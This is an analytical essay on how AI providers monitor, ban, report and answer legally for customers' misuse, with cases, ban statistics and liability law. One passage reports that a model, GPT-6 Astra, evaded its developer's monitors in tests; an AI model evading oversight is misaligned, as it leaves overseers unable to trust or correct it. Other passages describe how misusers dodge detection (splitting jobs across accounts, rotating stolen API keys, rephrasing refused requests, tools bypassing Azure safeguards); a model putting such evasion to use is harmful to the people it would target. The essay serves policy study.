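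A provider can't see how a customer uses a model that runs on the customer's own network. A customer can also use a hosted model to build a system that doesn't depend on it. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to develop a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on the service's premises with a local model, so the surveillance continued after Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the programming.

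Splitting a job among several accounts leaves less evidence in each. If the agency spread its 2,000 requests over 20 accounts, each account would send 100 requests and collect about five warnings, while a market researcher sending the same number would average 0.5. Five warnings would look suspicious on its own, but if all 10 million customers sent 100 ordinary requests each, about 1,600 of them would collect five or more by chance. The company would have to find the agency's 20 accounts among them, perhaps through shared payment details, as it did with the fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude.

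Stolen accounts make monitoring harder. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen API keys. For a month, the attacker's software rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners'.

Comparing accounts doesn't help much if a customer uses several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write instructions for video generators that other companies apparently ran. OpenAI could see the instructions but not necessarily the videos. Companies can share what they find, as Anthropic has done in several cases, but usually one of them has to become suspicious first.

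A long job by an AI agent can also be harmful even when each step looks harmless. A Russian procurement manager used Claude and browser agents to collect prices, look up suppliers and draft requests for quotes. Each task was mundane, but together they helped to get around European trade controls. Monitoring the whole job gives the provider a better chance of noticing such misuse.

OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. It is looking for misbehaviour by the model rather than by customers, but the monitoring might also reveal customers' misuse. Some of the monitors read the model's written reasoning, which may become less reliable. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in tests where the company told it to do so.

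Even a complete record may not reveal the misuse. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose customers believed they were talking to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented characters in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. The conversations were fraudulent because the studio advertised the service as fully human. No classifier could detect this from the conversations alone, and Anthropic would have had to look at the apps themselves.

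### Privacy and safety

One privacy argument against monitoring is that almost all the people the company watches are honest (99.999% in the example of 10 million accounts). Many of them also handle other people's secrets. Banks, law firms and drug companies follow rules on who may see legal papers, inside information or reports on a drug's side effects. Anthropic found that many such customers wanted their own staff to do any human review.

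Records can leak or become subject to a court order, and those from a false alarm can be kept after the suspicion has ended. If the monitor in the example wrongly flagged 10,000 accounts, Anthropic's rules would allow the company to keep their chats for two years and their scores for seven.

Monitoring can also expose honest work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says that researchers inadvertently tell Claude secrets that are valuable for defence, which gives AI companies insight that even governments lack. Anthropic presents this as a benefit of monitoring, but even a scientist whose work is harmless could reasonably see it as a reason not to confide in Claude.

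The safety case for monitoring is that misuse harms people who never agreed to the customer's privacy terms. The organisations that the Chinese hackers attacked had no say in whether Anthropic kept records, and Anthropic could hardly have warned them without any. Monitoring also protects customers. If a bank's API key is stolen, the bank may first learn of it when someone notices unusual requests, which is possible only by comparing them with the bank's normal use.

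Defenders of monitoring can add that software does nearly all the reading, that Anthropic logs human access and that it deletes most records after a month. These are real protections, but customers have to trust the company to keep them, and retention rules can change. In June 2026, customers with zero retention had to give it up to use Anthropic's newest models, though Anthropic later offered eligible customers a temporary exemption.

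Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents the two companies as taking opposite approaches, but both now offer automated monitoring of records that stay with the customer. This answers much of the privacy objection, though it makes false alarms harder to correct. OpenAI's staff can see, for example, that an alert is severe and related to hacking, but they can't read the exchange to find out whether the customer was only repairing its own website. An honest customer may have to hand over the files it wanted to keep private or accept whatever restriction OpenAI imposes. A dishonest one can refuse or hand over a misleading selection, and OpenAI then faces the problem that NSO and Paragon had with governments that would not open their logs.

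For most customers, keeping records briefly and having people review them only after a second check seems a reasonable compromise. A hospital or bank has a good claim to keep its own records, since it has trained staff and regulators. A reseller has a weaker claim if the provider doesn't know its users, because zero retention by the provider would then hide people nobody has vetted.

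## Enforcement: refusals, bans, lawsuits and their limits

When monitoring turns up a probable breach, the provider has to decide how severely to respond. More severe measures need stronger evidence, because they do more damage if the provider has misjudged the customer.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Speed | Harm if the provider is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The request and the conversation around it | Immediate | One unanswered question |
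| Blocked request | A filter's score for the exchange | Immediate | Interrupted work |
| Reduced service | Warning signs, often over several chats | Minutes to days | Worse answers, perhaps without the customer knowing |
| Warning | A probable breach | Hours to days | Annoyance |
| Suspension | Suspicion of a serious breach | The same day | Work stops until someone reviews the case |
| Ban | A confirmed breach | The same day, once confirmed | Loss of the account and whatever depends on it |
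| Report to police | A credible threat of serious harm | Days until police act | A search or arrest of a harmless person |
| Lawsuit | Enough to persuade a court | Weeks for an emergency order, years for a judgment | Legal costs and a public accusation |

A provider can skip steps or combine them. If it discovered the advertising agency's job for the ministry, it might block the next batch of posts at once, suspend the account that afternoon and hear the agency's explanation before deciding whether to ban it.

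### Refusals, blocks and reduced service

Refusals and blocks can look the same to a customer, but developers train refusals into the model, while blocks come from separate filters that the provider can tighten without retraining it. Whether the model refuses depends on the conversation, so a user who keeps arguing can sometimes get it to comply.

Neither requires the provider to know anything about the customer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. But the user kept talking to ChatGPT and asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Refusing one request could hardly stop an effort of that size.

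Reduced service also applies to a person's later requests. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when someone's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI is also working on having ChatGPT end conversations when someone fixates on seriously hurting another person. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when the question seems harmless.

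A partial restriction suits doubtful cases, since an honest user keeps most of the service. But users who don't know about a restriction can't contest it. Some paying Claude subscribers have complained of limits that appeared without any message, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Users Report Silent Account Restrictions With No Explanation*.

A warning prompts deliberate offenders to be more careful about getting caught, so it works best on people who didn't know the rule. Suspension is more useful when the provider can't yet tell what is going on, for example when an account's activity suddenly suggests that someone has stolen it.

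### Reports to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees then reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

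O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the attacker had also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. According to the AI Incident Database, the victims' families allege that the attacker followed OpenAI's own instructions for opening a new account after a ban. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) found that the attacker used the second account for eight months and got past some of ChatGPT's refusals by repeating or changing the requests.

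A ban was therefore the wrong measure to rely on, because it hardly interrupted the user's access and alerted nobody who could have intervened. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI's reviewers had recommended telling the authorities. Whether OpenAI is legally liable is for the courts to decide.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. It may now do so even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the 2025 account under the new rules. OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown of them, so outsiders can't tell how many involved real danger.

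A lower threshold also means more reports about people who pose no danger. On November 24, 2026, a man in Namyangju, South Korea, threatened in a chat with Claude to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which passed the details to the Korean police. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that officers searched his flat on December 2 and found no explosives. He told them he had been angry at Claude's answers and was swearing at it as a joke. The search came eight days after the threat, which is fairly quick for a cross-border case but would have been far too slow if he had built a bomb.

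Other reports have led to charges. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a woman who faced a felony charge four days after writing the threat to Claude. In August, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI had reported to the FBI pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation. The same month, Anthropic told police about a user who had threatened its chief executive, but they did not arrest or charge him.

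Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology can't reliably tell a novelist writing about a murder from someone planning one. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, he argues that a credible threat shows only in behaviour over several sessions. If he is right, a provider that keeps no records will either miss most threats or report people because of a single outburst. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, adds that AI companies lack the training and professional licence of therapists, who must sometimes warn potential victims. She also warns that monitoring tools may flag members of minority groups more often.

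Reports of child abuse images usually rest on firmer evidence than reports of violent text, because a file can be checked against known illegal ones, while a violent sentence may reflect a plan, a story or a bad mood. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material between January and June 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching files in this way. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same period, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

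### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The latest figures come from the company's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the older ones from that report's January 2026 edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
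|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. Many of the additional banned accounts may have been fraudulent ones opened in bulk. But the share of appeals that succeeded also tripled, so either the bans became less accurate or the reviewers became more lenient.

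The figures give only a wide range for the number of mistaken bans. If only the overturned bans were wrong, the error rate was about 0.4%. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, Anthropic wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. The true figure is probably closer to the lower one, since people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, though some honest users also give up or never find the appeal form.

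The ban totals also don't measure misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as a separate reason for a ban, and someone banned for that may have used Claude only for homework.

### When does a ban deter?

Suppose a forbidden job is worth 1,000 to a customer, who keeps the 1,000 even if caught. The provider catches half of such jobs and bans the customer each time. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught, one half, multiplied by what the customer loses from the ban.

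| | Customer with a disposable account | Customer that depends on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a ban | 50, the cost of a new account | 1,000,000, the value of the service |
| Expected penalty | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
| Expected result of the misuse | 1,000 − 25 = a gain of 975 | 1,000 − 500,000 = a loss of 499,000 |

The ban doesn't deter customers who can replace the account for 50, because their expected penalty would be only 50 even if the provider caught every forbidden job. The customer that depends on the service should follow the rules if the provider catches just over one forbidden job in 1,000. If the provider catches half of them, a ban deters customers when it costs them more than 2,000.

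The provider can do better against disposable accounts by stopping a job before the customer profits from it. Suppose a customer that gets caught earns nothing and also loses the 50. At a detection rate of one half, misuse still brings in 0.5 × 1,000 − 25 = 475 on average. Misuse becomes unprofitable only when the provider catches more than 95% of jobs. The provider can also make new accounts more expensive, which is a good reason to limit each person to one verified account. The Chinese developers that copied Claude used disposable accounts like these.

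Deterrence also depends on the customer weighing gains against losses. Losing access to a chatbot won't deter someone who intends to carry out a mass shooting and die in it.

A large customer may also lose less from a ban than you would expect from its bill. If the advertising agency can switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon, it loses only that much time. The penalty reaches 1,000,000 only if the agency has no good substitute or the other providers would also turn it away.

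### What enforcement costs the provider

Before enforcing a rule, the provider weighs the harm it would prevent against lost revenue and possible retaliation. Suppose a government ministry pays 200,000 a year for many services and misuses one, and retaliation would cost the provider 2,000,000. The provider could close the whole account or withdraw only the misused service.

| | Close the account | Withdraw one service |
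|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Lost revenue | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected retaliation | 10% × 2,000,000 = 200,000 | 2% × 2,000,000 = 40,000 |
| Balance | −100,000 | +180,000 |

On these numbers, the provider should withdraw the one service, much as Microsoft did when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions and kept the rest of the business. If the evidence were only 50% likely to be right, the expected harm prevented would fall to 120,000, still more than the cost of 60,000.

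However, most of the harm falls on other people. A provider that counts only the damage to its own reputation, say a tenth of the total, would compare 24,000 with 60,000 and do nothing. Retaliation can also outweigh everything else. Swiss cantons that recalled their regiments from France risked losing their salt supply, and Anthropic lost more than a contract in its dispute with the Pentagon.

A provider loses almost nothing by closing a disposable account, so the customers it can most easily ban are those whom bans deter least. Large customers know that a provider will hesitate to ban them. If the ministry expects to lose its 1,000,000 service in only one of every 100 cases that the provider detects, the expected penalty falls from 500,000 to 5,000. That penalty is still enough to deter misuse worth 1,000, but not misuse worth 10,000.

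### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure access

In July 2024 a Microsoft security team learned that someone had stolen a customer's key to an AI image generator and was using it to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but Microsoft said more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The thieves had collected them from public sources where customers had left them exposed.

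Microsoft calls the group behind this Storm-2139. Some members wrote tools to get around the safeguards of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Others adapted the tools and sold them, along with stolen access to the service, to users who made the pictures.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members speculated about who the defendants were after the filings became public in January. It adds that several people wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others in the group, and that some published the lawyers' personal details.

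In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who apparently lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. It said it was preparing to refer members of the group to prosecutors.

The case seems not to have produced a final judgment. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists none, and Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, mentions no judgment or convictions. Microsoft says that seizing the domains cut off the group's revenue. The lawsuit probably had most of its effect in the first few weeks, by taking the group's website and making its members afraid of one another.

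Courts have more trouble controlling people abroad. Microsoft sued three people in Vietnam whose operation had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft says seizing the operation's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. But according to Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), the defendants violated the first court order by continuing, and Microsoft needed a supplementary order in July 2024. Prison sentences usually require help from the defendants' own government. In February 2026, more than a year after Microsoft had seized the domains of a group that sold phishing kits, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two or three years in prison.

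### How theft differs from misuse

Storm-2139's members were not Microsoft's customers, so Microsoft could sue them simply for using the accounts. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses three defendants of getting into its systems unlawfully, even though they apparently made nothing that Microsoft's terms forbade. A customer, by contrast, has permission to use the account and does wrong only by misusing it.

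The legal claims differ accordingly. Microsoft accused the group of breaking laws on computer fraud, copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering, and of trespassing on its property. A provider suing the advertising agency would already know its identity, and would normally start with a claim for breach of contract.

Revoking a key stops a thief and a dishonest customer equally well. Afterwards, the victim of a theft needs a new key, while a customer that misused its own account should perhaps not get one. If the provider misjudges which one it is dealing with, it punishes a victim or gives an offender new access.

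Customers who open accounts by fraud can be treated both as customers in breach and as intruders, because they accept the provider's terms but under false identities. internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026) summarises a May 2026 ruling against a group that used shell companies and forged IDs to get certificates from Microsoft that made malicious programs look trustworthy. The group sold these certificates to other criminals. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025 without stopping the group, and the judge cited this as a reason for letting Microsoft seize the group's domain name.

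### Sharing warnings between providers

Microsoft also alleged that Storm-2139's tools worked with several other companies' models and with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A group like this can move to another provider when one locks it out, unless the providers warn each other.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies exchange information about the copying of models through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists the Tech Coalition among the company's industry partners on child safety. Anthropic has also shared findings from individual investigations. None of the companies has announced a common list of banned customers.

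Such a list would raise problems under competition law. If three companies that dominate a market agree not to serve somebody, they may be organising a boycott. Egan and Heim raised a similar concern about computing providers. The companies face less legal risk if they share only evidence, such as a pattern of prompts or the addresses that requests came from, and each decides for itself what to do.

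Model copying is an awkward place for AI companies to start cooperating on enforcement, because the suspects are their competitors and money is at stake. American authorities estimate that copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. A competition authority would have more reason to question this cooperation than to question warnings about hackers or people who threaten violence.

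Privacy law limits warnings about individuals. A South Korean lawyer's column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), explains that a company may have to show an urgent threat to someone's life or safety if it voluntarily gives a user's chats to investigators. The company could be accused of violating privacy if it reports the user and of negligence if it doesn't. Warning a competitor would presumably be harder to justify, because a competitor can close an account but can't protect a victim.

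Sharing also spreads mistakes. If Anthropic had passed on the names of the people affected by the 42,000 bans it later overturned, some of them might also have lost access to ChatGPT and Gemini without knowing why or where to appeal. Companies should share technical evidence freely but name people only after a human review, and they should send a correction whenever an appeal succeeds.

### Are bans arbitrary?

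No AI Lockout, a campaign by people who object to account bans, asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". It complains that a public post can sometimes get a company to reconsider a case, while ordinary users get "a form and silence". Businesses have more to lose. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* argues that a whole company can lose access to Claude at once, and that appeals and billing may lag behind the suspension. ConductAtlas finds nothing in Anthropic's usage policy that requires the company to warn customers first, give them time to correct a breach or let them appeal.

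Anthropic accepts appeals in practice. Banned users can log in to reach the form, and individual subscribers banned for breaking the usage policy can still export their data. The 42,000 overturned bans show that at least some appeals get a real review, although each of those bans cut off someone's access until it was reversed.

Providers have reasonable grounds for acting without notice. A warning would give a hacker time to finish an attack, and a detailed explanation would show a fraudster which signal to avoid. Providers also ban too many accounts to write to each owner individually. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans amount to about 63,000 a day.

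These arguments don't justify silence towards everyone. A provider can say which rule a customer broke, and roughly when, without revealing how it found out. If the reason is an unsupported location, the provider has little to hide. Reviewing appeals is also a much smaller job than explaining every ban. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. At ten minutes each, about 46 people working eight hours a day could read them all.

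Customers with a long and honest record should get more notice before the provider closes their accounts. If the advertising agency had used a model lawfully for three years before the ministry's job, the provider could suspend the sorting system, tell the agency what it had found and give it a week to reply before closing the account. The delay would do little harm, because the suspension would already have stopped the misuse. Somebody who opened an account yesterday with a stolen card has a much weaker claim to a week's notice.

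## Who answers for a customer's misuse

Closing an account may stop a customer's misuse, but it doesn't compensate the people already harmed. Victims can try to sue the customer, but it may have used a false name, may have gone bankrupt, or may be a foreign government with immunity in their courts. The provider is usually easier to find and richer. When victims or regulators turn to providers, they tend to reply that the customer broke the rules.

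### The case against the provider

That reply is weak if the provider could have prevented the misuse. The argument for making it answer has four premises:

1. The provider foresaw the misuse.
2. It could have detected the misuse at a reasonable cost.
3. It could have stopped the misuse.
4. Anyone who profits under those conditions shares responsibility.

A provider that is only partly responsible for a customer's misuse may still have to pay for all the harm. Suppose the misuse causes $1,000,000 of harm and a court holds the provider 10% responsible. If each party pays only its own share, the provider owes $100,000. But some legal systems let victims collect the whole sum from either party, so the provider would have to pay the full $1,000,000 if the customer had disappeared.

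The premises are easiest to accept when the provider knows what the customer plans to do. Suppose a man renting a truck tells the clerk he is going to drive it into his former employer's office. The clerk rents it to him anyway, and the man does what he said. The rental contract surely forbids this, but that doesn't excuse the clerk, because he had heard that the man would break it.

American courts call this negligent entrustment. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes a supplier liable for physical harm if it "knows or has reason to know" that the person receiving a thing is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. A supplier has "reason to know" if it has information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger, but it has no duty to look for such information. If the man had said nothing and behaved normally, the firm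 would not be liable under this test, even though every large rental firm knows that some customer will eventually do something terrible with a truck.

Profiting from a rental does not by itself make a provider liable for the customer's misuse. Under the Graves Amendment, a 2005 US federal law, a rental firm is not liable for a crash merely because it owns the vehicle. The victim has to show negligence or criminal wrongdoing by the firm itself.

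Negligent entrustment fits AI models imperfectly because it concerns physical things and physical harm, so the people the advertising agency profiled for the ministry could hardly rely on it. The Tumbler Ridge shooting fits better, because people died and OpenAI's staff had read some of the attacker's posts. But OpenAI had closed the account those posts came from, so much would depend on whether it should have recognised the attacker's second account.

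A supplier can also become responsible after the handover, if it learns of the planned misuse and can still prevent it. Suppose the man is already on the road when he phones the firm to announce his plan, and the firm can switch off the engine remotely. The firm did nothing wrong when it gave him the keys, but it is at fault if it now leaves the engine on. A company that runs a model on its own machines always has this kind of control, because it supplies the capability again with every request.

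### Does writing a rule prove foresight?

A developer that bans voter profiling has considered that customers might try it, but may not have expected this particular agency to do so. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. The court rejected the claim because knowing that the group was among the companies' billions of users did not amount to knowingly giving substantial help to the attack.

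If a written ban proved that a firm foresaw the misuse, firms would have a reason not to write one. Suppose two firms offer the same image generator. One forbids nude pictures of real people, and the other's terms don't mention them. Victims could then prove foresight only against the first firm, even though it had tried to prevent the harm.

The solution is to judge both the firm that banned a use and the firm that didn't by what a reasonable provider would have foreseen. If most of the industry bans that use, that is evidence against the firm that didn't. The firm that did gets credit for the ban only if it made some effort to enforce it.

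Liability for general-purpose tools needs a further limit, because any provider with millions of customers can foresee that some will misuse the product. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by people who bought its video recorders, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful uses. But the court noted that Sony's only contact with these users was at the point of sale. A provider that leases a capability stays in contact with its customers, so it can't rely on this defence as easily.

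It makes sense to assess each function of an AI model separately, by how likely and how harmful its misuse is and how much lawful use a safeguard would block. Many honest companies would suffer if language models refused to sort comments, but hardly anyone loses anything worth protecting when an image generator refuses to make fake nudes of strangers.

### A provider that never looks and one that misses

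Two providers lease the same model to similar customers. Each provider's customers would commit 100 misuses a year, and each misuse would do 10,000 of harm. One provider never looks. The other spends 100,000 a year on monitoring, stops 90 of the misuses and misses ten. Their yearly costs depend on the rule of liability:

| The provider pays for | Provider that never looks | Provider that looks |
|---|---|---|
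| Harm it knew about and allowed | 0 | 100,000 (monitoring) |
| Harm that reasonable care would have prevented | 900,000 | 100,000 (monitoring) |
| All harm | 1,000,000 | 200,000 (monitoring and ten misuses) |

If a provider is liable only for misuse it knows about, it has a reason not to look. Holding it liable for all misuse, or only for failing to take reasonable care, would give it a reason to monitor customers, but only the reasonable care rule excuses a provider that monitored well and still missed the misuse. That seems right, because customers can easily get past a good monitor by splitting up a job or disguising it.

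An online intermediary's legal liability depends heavily on what it knows. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores content for its users is not liable for illegal content if it has no actual knowledge of it. To be protected from damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access. The DSA rules out any general duty to monitor. A company doesn't lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily, which reduces the legal risk of investigating, but not investigating still costs less.

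There are good reasons for such protection. A platform that had to pay for every unlawful post it missed would delete lawful posts to be safe, and a provider of AI models in the same position would turn away customers whose work only looked odd. Monitoring everyone also reduces privacy, which the table leaves out.

It is less clear that AI companies should have this protection for what their models produce. The DSA's protection covers information that a user provides, which describes the recordings Unit 8200 stored with Microsoft fairly well, but the company's own system composes a model's answer. The main American protection, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, doesn't depend on what the company knew, but it too excludes content that the company helped to create. A picture that a model draws on request is hard to describe as the user's work alone.

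Reasonable care is therefore a better standard for companies that host models, as long as courts consider privacy when deciding what is reasonable. But a provider shouldn't escape responsibility just by promising customers that it won't look at how they use its service.

### Control and profit

It is fairer to judge a developer that publishes its model's weights by what it did before release, while it still had a choice, than by whether it could have stopped the misuse afterwards. The second test would let a developer avoid responsibility by giving up control. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before release.

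A customer refused by one provider would often go straight to a competitor, and providers may also cite this in their defense. But if this excused one provider, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for a misuse that any of them could have refused to support. The defense works better as an argument for rules that bind the whole industry.

The argument for blaming the provider doesn't need to rest on profit. A firm that lent the man a truck for free after hearing his plan would be just as much to blame. Profit can be a reason to make the firm pay more, and it can explain why a provider chose not to look, but the argument is better without it because it then covers free services too.

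### The EU AI Act's division of duties

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between "providers", who develop an AI system and market it under their own name, and "deployers", who use one under their own authority for non-private purposes. The agency would be a deployer. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

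For high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, the provider must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse and describe them in its instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system and report serious risks. These duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) set out the new timetable:

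| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models, with fines possible a year later |
| August 2, 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to disclose deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
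| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties in areas such as hiring, credit and policing |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys |

The ban of December 2026 already holds providers responsible for some foreseeable misuse. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the banned material. A provider also breaks it if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material.

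The recitals, the explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, adding filters, setting usage restrictions and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Usage restrictions are only one item on the list, so William Fry, an Irish law firm, thinks a provider that relied on its contract terms alone would struggle to show it had done enough. A provider's responsibility increases with its control. One that keeps control through a website or platform may also have to follow up and report misuse, and what counts as a reasonable correction for an open-source release depends partly on how the developer distributed the system.

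Elsewhere in the Act, a contract term can protect a developer much better. If a customer turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes some sense, because the customer now carries the main duties, but a customer that ignores the term may run a hiring tool without the information it needs to do so safely.

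### WhatsApp v. NSO

NSO Group, whose terms limit Pegasus to fighting serious crime, has tested in court whether a supplier can leave all responsibility to its customers. WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on 1,400 devices in 20 countries. According to Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users*, NSO argued that it merely sold its services to government agencies, which chose the targets. It also claimed the immunity its government customers would have had, but an appeals court rejected this claim in 2021.

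In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. NSO's customers used a modified version of WhatsApp to send messages through WhatsApp's real servers, and these messages let Pegasus infect the targets' phones. NSO appeared to admit this. The judge also penalised NSO for repeatedly failing to hand over evidence, especially Pegasus's source code.

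A jury awarded $168 million against NSO in May 2025, according to HWSW's *Fittyet hány az amerikai bíróság ítéletére a Pegasus fejlesztője*. That October, the judge found the $167 million in punitive damages excessive, reduced the award to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). That is less than a tenth of the revenue NSO says it lost by suspending or dropping six customers in 2022 and 2023. The injunction was probably the more serious penalty, since NSO needs ways into phones and WhatsApp is on billions of them.

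The injunction has been hard to enforce. In *Fighting Spyware* (June 2026), Meta accused NSO of trying to trick people into clicking malicious links and of creating test accounts on WhatsApp. Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, but the judge refused in October (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Meta had relied on one investigator's statement about 23 accounts and withheld details of how he had linked them to NSO, because spyware companies could learn from those details. The judge called this "a calculated risk" and found that the evidence was not clear and convincing. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for fear of exposing security information.

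The liability ruling establishes that a company can be liable for a hacking tool even though its customers choose the targets. It doesn't settle whether NSO must compensate the people whose phones its customers infected, because the plaintiffs were the companies whose service carried the attacks. It also offers little guidance on general-purpose products. Pegasus exists to break into phones, so the court didn't need to decide what NSO should have foreseen or how closely it should have watched its customers. NSO's appeal against the injunction was still pending in June 2026.

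### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a general-purpose chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had it undress people in photographs, including children, by typing a few words. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

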